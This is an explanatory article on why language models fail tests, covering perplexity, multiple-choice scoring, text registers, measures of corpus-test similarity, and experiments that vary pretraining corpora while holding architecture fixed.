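# Pretraining text, test text and architecture: finding out why a language model fails a test

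## What a language model's test score depends on

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, such as the words that might come next in a sentence. The systems behind today's chatbots are large neural networks that learned to do this from enormous quantities of writing. Researchers compare such models by testing how well they predict unseen text, answer school science questions, or work out whom a pronoun refers to. When a model does badly, the design of the network is sometimes at fault. In other cases, the network learned from text that looked little like the test, or learned a kind of prediction that didn't require the skill being tested, and the same design would have passed with different training. Researchers need experiments to tell these cases apart.

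### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, single characters, all from a fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" (they cut the vocabulary to four words for the purpose). If the text goes on with "all", the model's surprise is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats, a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. If it goes on with "that", the surprise is 2.53 nats. The loss of a model on a text of n tokens is the average of these surprises:

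L = −(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of k means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among k equally likely options.

Jurafsky and Martin use a language with only three words, red, blue and green, as an example, with the test text "red red red red blue". Model A gives every word probability 1/3, so its loss is ln 3, about 1.10, and its perplexity is 3. Model B learned from text in which red was very common, and gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. It gives the whole test text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or 0.041, so its loss is 0.64 and its perplexity is 1.89, better than A's. If the test text is "blue blue blue blue red" instead, A's perplexity is still 3, but B's rises to 6.6. Both models are tables of three probabilities, so they differ only because of their training text, and which one scores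 better depends on the test text.

Perplexities are comparable only between models that use the same vocabulary, because perplexity is averaged over tokens and different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Models with lower perplexity usually perform better on tasks, but not always.

### From pretraining to a multiple-choice score

Pretraining starts from a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. The network predicts each token of a huge corpus in turn, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to lower the loss. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The network's objective is what it has to predict, which is the next token for most current models and a word hidden in the middle of a passage for some others. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Fine-tuning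 continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents or questions paired with good answers.

Base models tend to ramble when someone asks them a question, so testers often avoid asking for an answer at all. They take a question x with candidate answers a₁ to aₖ, compute how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the item as correct if the right answer comes out on top. The score of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

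ℓᵢ = Σⱼ ln P(j-th token of aᵢ | x, earlier tokens of aᵢ)

*In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that comparing the summed log-probabilities of the answer options confines the model to those options, and so gives meaningful results even for checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. Every extra token lowers the sum, so the raw score favours short answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists three corrections: divide by the number of tokens, divide by the number of bytes, or subtract the log-probability that the answer has without the question. Testers must also decide whether to show the model only the question and score each full answer (the cloze format), or to show it all the answers with letters attached and score the letters.

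The way a test is set up and scored can change how models rank. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models of two billion weights each that differed only in their pretraining corpus. One setup used the cloze format, no length correction and plain accuracy. The other used lettered answers, a length correction and the probability of the right answer, and averaged the tasks differently. The two setups ranked the models in largely reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and the corpus that came first under one came last under the other.

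Even within a single test setup, a score can reflect wording rather than knowledge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares an English model trained on a corpus with a Spanish model trained on a machine translation of it, testing each on school science questions in its own language. At one billion weights, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. Dividing by token count, a standard correction, widened the gap to eight points. When the models had to write out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, but this is limited evidence of equal knowledge because answers had to match a reference exactly and both scores were low. As a further control, the paper includes an English model trained on text translated into Spanish and back, which kept the content but changed the wording. Scoring every option, right or wrong, by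 the most probable of up to six phrasings reduced the gaps between matched models to less than one point.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

Nearly all large language models today are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention revises the long list of numbers that represents each token. Attention compares the token with the earlier tokens, gives each of them a weight, and mixes in their contents in proportion, so the 900th token can draw directly on the third. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The model can use only the text inside its window, which is the amount it can take in at once. Attention takes no account of word order unless the designers add information about position.

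A recurrent network reads from left to right and keeps a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, which it updates after each token. It can use earlier text only through that state. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent design before the transformer, uses learned gates to control what the state keeps and drops. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, use an update simple enough for hardware to compute in parallel during training. A recurrent network does the same amount of work per token however long the text grows, but its fixed-size state cannot hold unlimited text word for word, so there is some reason to expect trouble with exact recall over long distances.

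N-gram models, an older and cruder design, show the effect of architecture clearly. An n-gram model is a table of how often each word follows the one or two words before it. Jurafsky and Martin built such tables from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured perplexity on other text from the same newspaper. Perplexity was 962 for a table that ignored context, 170 for one that used the preceding word, and 109 for one that used the preceding two (a trigram model). The corpus and test text were the same for all three, so the differences came from the design.

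### Registers and corpora

Texts differ in register as well as subject. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, adopts the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad's definition of register as a language variety "associated with a particular situation of use", including its communicative purposes. The linguistic features follow from the situation. A recipe, for example, is full of imperatives because its reader is cooking while reading it. Biber's statistical work places registers along continuous scales, such as from involved to informational or from narrative to non-narrative, so the named categories are convenient labels without sharp boundaries.

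The related terms topic, domain and quality cause confusion. Topic is what a text is about, so a match report, a forum quarrel and an encyclopedia entry can all share the topic of football. Domain is the term used most in natural language processing (NLP). *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls it overloaded because it usually refers to data that share a topic or genre, and *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) uses it to cover both. Quality is a judgement of how useful a document is for training. Filters meant to measure it are often classifiers built to favour text resembling Wikipedia or books, so they can unintentionally change the mix of registers. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a less thoroughly cleaned web corpus because more cleaning might have removed more of some registers than of others.

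The corpora that come up most often in pretraining differ in register and also in whether their documents are whole.

| Corpus | Registers it mainly holds | Document structure |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedic description; almost no conversation or opinion | Whole articles |
| One Billion Word | News reporting, with some quoted speech | Single sentences in random order |
| Books | Narrative and fictional dialogue; exposition in non-fiction | Very long documents |
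| Filtered web crawls, such as C4 or FineWeb | Description, news, blogs, opinion, advertising, forums; some instructions | Whole pages of very uneven length |
| Mixed collections, such as The Pile or Dolma | All of the above, plus academic papers, code and chat or social media | Varies by source |

The way a corpus is built can limit what a test on it measures, as One Billion Word shows. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, built it from news text, removed duplicate sentences (which cut 2.9 billion words to about 0.8 billion) and shuffled the remaining sentences. They warned that it was no use for studying models that carry context from one sentence to the next. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, quote a typical item, "Well, Dexter caught up with me." No model can learn from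 the corpus who Dexter is. In their view, a good score measures the ability to produce sentences like those in news from 2011 or earlier. They trained three transformers of identical design on web pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020, and perplexity on One Billion Word was worse for each later year. They attributed this to the passage of time, though the make-up of the web crawls may also have changed over those years.

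Web text includes many kinds of writing. Myntti and colleagues worked with a large English web corpus in which a classifier had labelled each document by register. It held roughly 695 billion tokens of informational description, 545 billion of narrative (news and blogs), 421 billion of advertising and other persuasion, 416 billion of opinion, 314 billion of forum discussion, 100 billion of instructions, 32 billion of interviews and speeches, and 20 billion of lyrics and poems. These figures are estimates, because some documents carry more than one label and the classifier makes mistakes. They show that a model trained on a large amount of web text can still see more than thirty times as much description as lyrics and poems.

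### From a failed test to the architecture

Chelba and colleagues already named the main influences on a language model's performance in 2013: the amount of training data, its quality and its match to the test data, and the modelling technique. A fuller version, for today's models, is

S = f(A, C, O, B, H, T) + ε

where S is the score, A the architecture, C the pretraining corpus and O the objective. B is the amount of training, meaning the number of tokens and the size of the network that processes them. H is the tuning, the settings such as the learning rate that the trainers choose, and T is the test together with its format and scoring rule. The last term, ε, is the chance variation between repeated runs. Nothing guarantees that f splits into separate contributions that one could add up. One architecture may win on a billion words and lose on ten million, which is what statisticians call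 an interaction. C and T can also be entangled in a way that flatters the model: if the questions of a public test are on the web, a web corpus may contain them.

Published rankings seldom hold any of these factors constant. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, estimated that BERT, from 2018, was trained on 3.3 billion words and T5, from 2019, on about 130 billion. T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, more than 20 points above BERT's score a few months earlier. Both were transformers with similar objectives, and Linzen attributed the gain mainly to scale, but a reader who treated the ranking as a comparison of architectures would have credited it to a new design.

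The inference from a failed test to a faulty architecture makes the same mistake in a more tempting form:

1. Model M has architecture A and learned from corpus C.
2. M fails test T.
3. Therefore no model with architecture A can do T.

Lines 1 and 2 report a single value of f, for one corpus, one objective, one budget and one set of tuning choices. Line 3 is about every value f could take with A held fixed. It follows if we add the premise that if any course of training could produce a model of architecture A that passes T, then M's training would have produced one. Without that premise, M's failure is compatible with an architecture that would have passed after training on different text, or more of it. Line 2 can also be less certain than it looks, since Janeiro and colleagues' Spanish model scored lower without, as far as anyone could tell, having learned less.

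A trigram model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* will predict Shakespeare badly. Jurafsky and Martin call statistical models "pretty useless" when the training and test text differ that much. This failure doesn't show that trigram models cannot model Shakespeare, because one trained on his own 884,647 words generates lines such as "Fly, and will rid me these news of price." A trigram model also fails when the test asks for a word that depends on a name ten words back. No training text can fix this, because the model uses only the previous two words, so we can attribute this failure to the architecture without knowing what the model was trained on.

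Such a short proof is rarely possible for modern networks, so the usual substitute is to compare two models. If a second model with a different architecture passes T after training on the same corpus, with the same objective and budget and equally careful tuning, then the corpus held enough for some network to learn the skill. This makes it more believable that architecture A cannot learn the skill, but doesn't prove it, because A might succeed with more text or different text. The comparison supports only the claim that A does worse than the second model on T, given this corpus and budget.

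Blaming the corpus for a poor score also assumes that the model would have done better if trained on text like the test. Suppose the corpus C is newswire and the test text T is casual conversation. The two differ, but a model of the same design might do just as badly on T after training only on conversation, because some text is hard to predict whatever a model was trained on. Measuring how much of the failure the mismatch explains requires a reference model trained on text like the test with the same budget.

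## Measuring how far the pretraining text is from the test text

Before blaming the pretraining corpus or the architecture for a failed test, researchers can measure how different the corpus is from the test text. They can count words and phrases in both, which doesn't require a model, or run the model on the test text and record its loss. Determining whether the difference caused the failure is harder.

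### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measure is shared vocabulary. If V_T is the set of distinct words in the test text and V_C the set in the corpus, the shared vocabulary is

|V_T ∩ V_C| / |V_T|

One measure is the share of the test text made up of words that occur in the pretraining text. It helps when the corpus is small or in another language, but it hardly varies for large web corpora. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared samples of two filtered web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, with sets of benchmark questions. Words that occur at least once in the samples made up more than 99.95% of the benchmark text.

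How often each word occurs is more informative. Let P_T(w) be the share of the test text that consists of the word w, and P_C(w) its share of the corpus. The unigram cross-entropy is

H(P_T, P_C) = −Σ P_T(w) ln P_C(w) = H(P_T) + KL(P_T‖P_C)

This is the loss of a model that is only a table of the corpus's word frequencies. The first part, the entropy H(P_T), is the loss that would remain if the table held the test text's own frequencies. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from using the corpus's frequencies instead. Model B in the previous section was such a table, with red at 0.8 and blue and green at 0.1 each. On "red red red red blue" its loss of 0.64 consists of 0.50 of entropy and 0.14 of divergence. On "blue blue blue blue red" the entropy is still 0.50, but the divergence is 1.39. Shared vocabulary is 100% in both cases, so it does not reflect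 this difference.

Counting single words doesn't measure phrasing, so researchers also count n-grams, which are runs of n words. N-gram coverage is the share of the test text's distinct n-grams that also occur in the corpus. Computing it for a corpus of trillions of words used to require scanning the whole corpus, but *The COUNT* (2026) provides n-gram counts for all of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Very long matches are a sign that the corpus may contain the test itself. Kim and colleagues searched samples of four corpora for any run of thirteen words that also occurs in a benchmark item. For nine of twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in each sample, but 4.9% of SciQ's science questions matched in the FineWeb-Edu sample. Researchers have run similar searches for Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles.

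Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, propose a further measure. KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as the test text has one n-gram that the corpus lacks, so they replaced it with the accuracy one would expect from using the corpus's frequencies as guesses at the test text's frequencies:

A = 1 − Σ P_T(g) · |P_T(g) − P_C(g)|

where the sum runs over the n-grams g in the test text. For model B's corpus, A is 0.98 on the mostly red text and 0.32 on the mostly blue one. With real text the values crowd together near 1. An n-gram that makes up 0.1% of the test text and never occurs in the corpus lowers A by only 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth. The formula is therefore useful for ranking corpora, and the most frequent n-grams largely decide the ranking.

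### Seven corpora and nine tasks

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni tested both n-gram coverage and A against what models learned. They used the text of seven classification datasets as small corpora, ranging from 56,000 to 100 million words: film reviews, tweets, two sets of online comments, news, medical abstracts, and short questions. All their models had BERT's architecture and learned to predict hidden words. Some started from random weights and were trained on only one small corpus. Others started from the published BERT, which had already been trained on books and Wikipedia, and continued training on one small corpus. They then scored each model on nine tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, by training a simple classifier on the model's internal representations with between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples.

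When the small corpus came from the same source as the task, a model trained on it alone usually did about as well as BERT, though it had seen only a tiny fraction of the text. The exception was the corpus of 56,000 words of questions. Continuing BERT's training on matched text gave the largest gains. Continuing it on unmatched text gave mixed results, which similarity helped to predict. Across all tasks, the rank correlation between the gain over BERT and the similarity of the added corpus was 0.74 for n-gram coverage and 0.57 for A. On the two-way classification tasks, it was 0.76 for coverage and 0.80 for A.

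These correlations are strong, but they may partly reflect corpus size rather than similarity, since a longer text contains more distinct phrases and so has higher coverage. The amount of training matters too. The model trained only on film reviews scored 61.7 after 40 passes over its corpus and 84.1 after 80, while BERT scored 81.4. Stopping at 40 passes would have made film reviews look like poor pretraining text for a test on film reviews.

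### Register, length and format

Word counts mix up topic and register. To measure register separately, researchers train a classifier on documents that people have labelled, run it over both the corpus and the test text, and compare the shares of each register. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares gives a distance from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no register in common). This distance leaves out how much relevant text the model was trained on. In the web corpus that Myntti and colleagues labelled, instructions made up about 4% of the total, so a test written entirely as instructions would be at a distance of about 0.96. But that 4% is 100 billion tokens, more than many research models are trained on in total. The classifier is also less reliable on test items of a sentence or two than on whole web pages like those it learned from.

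Researchers should compare both sentence lengths and document lengths, which are easy to count. Among the datasets that Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni used, the average film review was more than sixteen times as long as the average tweet. A model predicts later tokens better because it has more context, so short documents tend to have a higher average loss whatever they are about. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in text from fringe online communities. Perplexity was high on the short posts of the social network Gab and low on long threads from 4chan, and the difference probably had little to do with how well the models had learned either community's language. Comparing the loss only on, say, the first fifty tokens of each document removes much of the problem.

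### Loss per domain

*Paloma* is a collection of test texts for computing the loss from the previous section separately for each domain, or kind of writing. Magnusson and colleagues drew the texts from 16 sources and divided them into 546 domains by labels such as the Reddit forum, programming language or branch of Wikipedia. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain because loss on a small sample is noisy.

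For a fair comparison, the models must differ only in their pretraining corpus. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with one billion weights each, each on about 150 billion tokens from one of C4, mC4-en, Falcon RefinedWeb, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma. Everything else was the same, including the vocabulary. They also removed any training document that shared a paragraph of thirteen or more tokens with the test texts, except for code, where short repeated lines make this check useless. When vocabularies differ, they recommend dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes in the text rather than the number of tokens.

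Three of the six corpora (C4, mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb) come only from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models trained on them had extremely high perplexity on a few domains. The C4 model's perplexity reached 391,171 on RedPajama's collection of arXiv papers, whereas treating every token in its vocabulary as equally likely would have given about 50,000. On another collection of academic papers, prepared differently, its perplexity was 14. RedPajama's papers contain a lot of LaTeX, the markup scientists use to typeset formulas, which web filters may have removed from C4. Since the two collections overlap in subject matter, the failure came mostly from the format. The three models whose corpora included sources beyond the web crawl had no such failures. An average over all domains would have hidden that the failures were confined to a few of them.

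Even within a domain, the average loss depends heavily on a small set of tokens. About 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss because those tokens are so common. A model can therefore get a good average loss on medical text by predicting "the" and "of" well while knowing few medical terms.

### Why a high loss does not prove mismatch

Suppose a model trained on encyclopedia articles has a loss of 2.4 on new encyclopedia articles and 3.2 on dialogue. (These numbers are invented.) It is tempting to say that the mismatch costs 0.8 nats. But dialogue may be harder to predict in itself, because people change the subject, leave things out and answer in ways that depend on what they can see around them. Suppose a reference model of the same architecture, trained on other dialogue, has a loss of 3.0 on the same test. Then

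mismatch = L_M(T) − L_R(T) = 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2

where M is the original model, R the reference model and T the dialogue. The other 0.6 would have been there even with the right training text. In terms of perplexity, training on the right corpus would have lowered it from about 24.5 to about 20.1, while the encyclopedia articles themselves stand at about 11.0.

The correction can go wrong in several ways. If the dialogue corpus is too small, the reference model's loss will be too high, and the mismatch will look smaller than it is, or even negative. If the test conversations leaked into the reference model's training text, its loss will be too low and the mismatch will look too large. If two runs of the same model differ by 0.1, a mismatch of 0.2 needs more than one run to establish. The subtraction also isolates the effect of the corpus for only one architecture and budget. The reference model's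 loss of 3.0 doesn't measure how unpredictable dialogue is, since a different architecture trained on the same dialogue might reach 2.7.

Training a reference model takes a lot of compute, so training one for each of 546 domains is impractical. Magnusson and colleagues instead took models trained on six different corpora and used their median perplexity on each domain as a rough guide to its difficulty. A model whose perplexity is above the median by the same amount on every domain is probably just weaker, whereas one whose perplexity is much higher than the median only on particular domains was probably trained on too little text of that kind. The median can mislead when most of the models were trained on too little of the same kind of text. If all six corpora had been short of dialogue, for example, dialogue would have looked difficult.

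Comparing corpora by the training loss that models reach on them fails for the same reason, because easier text gives a lower loss whether or not it is useful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) therefore compares corpora by benchmark results.

### Does similarity predict accuracy?

A low loss on a kind of text is of limited interest if the model still gets the questions wrong. Many researchers had assumed that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining text. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested this with six measures:

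- the KL divergence between the frequencies of word pairs in the pretraining corpus and the task;
- MAUVE, which compares two collections of texts after another model has turned each text into a list of numbers (an embedding);
- the cosine similarity (closeness of direction) between a task example's embedding and that of the nearest document in the entire corpus;
- the average cosine similarity to the 1,000 nearest documents;
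- the model's perplexity on the question;
- its perplexity on the correct answer, given the question.

The pretraining corpora were The Pile for Pythia-6.9B and C4 for T5 v1.1 XL. Flan-T5 XL had further training on over 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions.

When the task stayed the same and only its language changed, Pythia tended to be more accurate on text closer to The Pile. The researchers took a thousand posts from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, machine-translated them from English into six other languages, and asked Pythia which forum each post came from. Pythia did best in English, the language closest to The Pile. When they translated only part of each post, accuracy tended to fall as the translated part grew. The same happened with XNLI, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another.

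Across different tasks, the relationship mostly disappeared. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tasks that includes logic puzzles and guessing films from emoji, the correlation between word-pair divergence and Pythia's accuracy was −0.06. None of the thirty correlations was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Two came fairly close, the correlations of −0.67 and −0.64 between word-pair divergence and Flan-T5's accuracy, and both were in the direction the similarity hypothesis predicts. With about sixteen tasks, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.7 in magnitude to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Yauney and colleagues say that they did not disprove the hypothesis, and that the benchmarks may all have been similar enough to the corpora for the differences not to matter.

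They also compared examples within each task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't affect the result. Examples that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to any document in The Pile than examples it got wrong. The same was true of T5, fine-tuned on GLUE's sentence-classification tasks, when they measured closeness to C4 and to the fine-tuning examples. The two cosine scores were correlated, but otherwise the measures didn't agree with each other, so an example can be similar to the corpus by one measure and not by another.

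Their most telling control reused the forum posts but asked whether the author had posted before or after noon, instead of which forum the post came from. The text and its similarity to The Pile barely changed, but Pythia did no better than chance, so the difficulty came from the question.

### Changing the corpus with the test held fixed

Yauney and colleagues suggested that pretraining on corpora chosen to be more or less like a task could show whether similarity causes accuracy. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports such an experiment. Its method, BETR, uses embeddings to find web documents close to a benchmark's training questions, trains a classifier to recognise such documents, and keeps the 10% of the corpus that the classifier ranks highest. The researchers trained models with seven billion weights on 140 billion tokens selected for one benchmark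 at a time. Selecting for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, gave 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Selecting for MMLU gave 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU, so changing the corpus alone raised the MMLU score by 24.3 points from just above chance. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions changed the average score by only 0.2 points, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

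Kim and colleagues offer a good explanation of why the 2023 study found so little. They trained transformers from scratch on different corpora with the same recipe, then compared unigram cross-entropy with accuracy. These are their results for models of 3.36 billion weights trained on 60 billion tokens (cross-entropy is in bits, each worth 0.69 nats):

| Corpus | ARC-Easy: cross-entropy | ARC-Easy: accuracy | HellaSwag: cross-entropy | HellaSwag: accuracy |
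|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7% | 11.21 | 46.6% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2% | 11.06 | 48.5% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8% | 11.04 | 49.0% |

Within each benchmark, a corpus with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy, even though the order of the corpora reverses between benchmarks. Across benchmarks, cross-entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. FineWeb-Edu has almost the same cross-entropy on ARC-Easy's school science questions as on HellaSwag, but the accuracies differ by 27 points. Benchmarks differ in their entropy H(P_T) and in the difficulty of their questions. Yauney and colleagues compared mostly across tasks, where these differences can hide the effect of the corpus.

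Unigram cross-entropy ranked the three corpora in the same order as accuracy did on all nine benchmarks. Cross-entropy over word pairs matched the accuracy order on seven, and a common similarity score that gives extra weight to rare words matched it on one. The nine matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the benchmarks produced only three different orders, and on MMLU all three models scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give.

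The selection experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence, because it changes the text within one corpus. They kept the 20% of FineWeb-Edu documents whose words best matched seven benchmarks and trained models of 1.34 billion weights on 70 billion tokens. These models averaged 61.9% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for models trained on randomly chosen documents. On four other benchmarks the averages were 43.4% and 42.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues describe the gains as an upper bound, since they used the target benchmarks to select the documents. They also tested BETR, which raised accuracy on the target benchmarks too, in one setting by slightly more than their own method. BETR shifted word frequencies only about a quarter as far, so something other than word frequency in the documents it selected must have helped.

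Word frequency did not predict scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. DCLM was the closest corpus to BLiMP by word frequency but produced the worst score, 61.0%, against 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu. A measure of syntax may work better. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) compares models trained on text translated into English from different languages. Among 19 models trained on a gigabyte of text each, BLiMP accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with how closely the original language resembles English, and almost none with the size of the corpus. With 100 megabytes each, none of the factors tested predicted accuracy.

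How often a particular name appears in the pretraining text can matter too. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 2,000 people, places, products and other entities. Models' judgements of how popular each one is followed its frequency in the pretraining corpus more closely than they followed its Wikipedia page views. This is evidence about models' opinions rather than their accuracy, but it shows the same dependence on what the corpus contains.

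### What a distance can and cannot establish

A distance measure can rank several corpora for one test if it suits what the test requires. It can also show that a kind of text is missing, as LaTeX is from C4. Either result is a good reason to suspect the corpus and try a different one before redesigning the network.

The distance cannot show that the mismatch caused the failure. A model may cope well with text far from its corpus, and corpora close to a test may differ from the others in unmeasured ways, such as how carefully they were filtered. A small distance doesn't show that the architecture is at fault either. The before-or-after-noon question used familiar text, but Pythia most likely failed it because the posts contain little evidence of the answer, in which case no architecture would have passed. The model might also have had too little training, or an objective that didn't reward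 the skill.

Averages over all words can also hide the words on which models differ most. *LongTail-Swap* builds test sentences around the rare words of a given pretraining corpus, so the tester knows how little the model saw of each word. Differences between architectures were much larger on these words than on common ones. A model that looks adequate on frequent words may still be bad at learning from a few examples, and a similarity score dominated by frequent words would not show this.

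All the counting measures need the pretraining corpus. Many developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to estimate its make-up, for example from text the model generates freely. Outsiders can still measure loss per domain if they have access to the model's probabilities, and they can train their own reference model. But if they don't know the original model's architecture and training budget, they can't match them, and the difference in loss between the two models no longer isolates the effect of the corpus.

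## Changing the corpus and keeping the architecture

The most direct way to find out whether pretraining text caused a failure is to train the same architecture on different text, with the same objective, amount of training and tuning. If the second model passes the test, the architecture was capable of passing. If it fails too, the question stays open, because a third corpus might have worked. Researchers can now run such experiments on networks of up to a few billion weights, and some of the differences between corpora are large. Changing only one thing about the text is harder, since news differs from conversation in vocabulary, sentence length, document length and much else.

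### What encyclopedias and newswire leave out

An encyclopedia article describes its subject in third-person statements and stays on one topic. A news report does much the same for an event. Such text is well edited and easy to collect, and some early models were trained on little else. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) puts BERT's corpus at 76% Wikipedia and 24% books.

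A network trained to predict tokens learns what follows a question from examples of questions followed by answers, and an encyclopedia contains very few. It also contains few commands. *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists* (2018) notes that imperatives seldom occur in newspaper articles and are less common than one would expect even when people talk to machines. In one set of requests to an entertainment assistant, at most 31% began with a bare verb. Encyclopedias also lack dialogue, so a model trained on them gets almost no practice with replies such as "No, the other one", which make sense only in light of the previous remark.

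Physical facts are also scarce in text because people write down what seems worth telling, and hardly anyone reports that a dropped cup fell. Researchers call this reporting bias, and *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a test of basic knowledge about objects and people, gives it as a reason why models might struggle with questions that nobody designed to be hard. *PIQA* (2019), a test about handling everyday objects, reported that the best pretrained models of its day lacked some of the most basic physical knowledge, and took this as evidence that language alone is a limited way to learn about the world. But recipes and repair guides do state physical facts, because their readers need them, so the models' failure may have depended on which text they had learned from.

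Uniform documents also limit what a model can learn. Every encyclopedia article has one anonymous voice, so a model trained only on such articles has no examples from which to learn that "I" can refer to a different person from one line to the next.

Finally, the test may come in a form that is unfamiliar to the model. In *The Turking Test* (2020), researchers gave a language model instructions for writing questions about a passage. The model sometimes continued the passage instead of following the instructions, for example by adding to a news article's list of highlights. The instructions for one dataset ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the model's outputs contained one. Pretraining rewards continuing the text, so a continuation is little evidence of whether the model understood the passage.

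### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues tested the effect of register by training a separate model on each register of the web corpus that a classifier had sorted by register. They drew up to 100 billion tokens from each one. Every model was a Llama-style transformer with 1.71 billion weights, and all of them used the same tokenizer and settings and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Myntti and colleagues also trained models on an unsorted sample of the same corpus, a sample of FineWeb, and several mixtures of registers.

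The models were then tested on nine multiple-choice tests, with no fine-tuning and no worked examples in the prompt. The tests were HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles), SIQA (social situations), CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions. The averages below give each test equal weight.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, description, opinion and hybrid documents, in equal parts | 47.5% |
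| The same four plus narrative | 47.2% |
| Instructions, description and hybrid documents | 46.6% |
| FineWeb | 46.6% |
| Hybrid documents, both instructive and informational | 46.5% |
| Unsorted web corpus | 45.7% |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Informational description (wikis, information sites) | 43.7% |
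| Forum discussion | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News alone | 41.8% |
| Advertising | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

After the first two billion tokens, all the models scored between 32% and 35%. By the end of training, the description model had gained more than ten points and the lyrics model less than four. As Myntti and colleagues acknowledge, the lyrics model was unlikely to do well, because none of the nine tests measures anything a model would learn from poems. The opinion model did surprisingly well, matching the instructions model, though few people would pick reviews, opinion blogs and sermons as high-quality training text. Adding opinion text to the best three-part mixture also raised its score by about a point.

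Adding forum discussion to the mixture of five lowered the average to 46.4%. Forum text may do harm, or it may only have taken space from better text, since the total stayed at 100 billion tokens. The best mixture beat the unsorted corpus by 1.8 points and FineWeb by 1.0. Myntti and colleagues call the gains from mixing major, but they trained one model per corpus, so a difference of a point or less could be chance. The gap of more than nine points between description and lyrics is much less likely to be chance.

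Scores on the separate tests are more informative than the averages. Among the main registers, informational description, the one closest to an encyclopedia, produced the best model on MMLU and both halves of ARC, but a mediocre or poor one on the other tests. (On the easy half of ARC, the narrower class of plain description did better still.) The model trained on instructions beat almost all others on PIQA and HellaSwag but was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Training on narrative helped with social situations and pronouns, but the resulting model barely beat guessing on the difficult science questions.

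The same network did better on PIQA when trained on instructions than when trained on an equal number of tokens of encyclopedic text. A research group that had trained only the encyclopedic model might have wrongly concluded from its mediocre score that a transformer of this size has trouble with physical common sense.

### News on its own and news as a supplement

The corpus held 404 billion tokens of news, so a shortage of text does not explain the news model's poor result. Much of the narrative register must itself be news, yet the narrative model scored 2.4 points higher than the news model, so the blogs and other stories in it seem to have helped a good deal. The news model beat the narrative model only on MMLU and the hard ARC questions. Myntti and colleagues suggest that news articles cover some of MMLU's subjects, such as politics and business.

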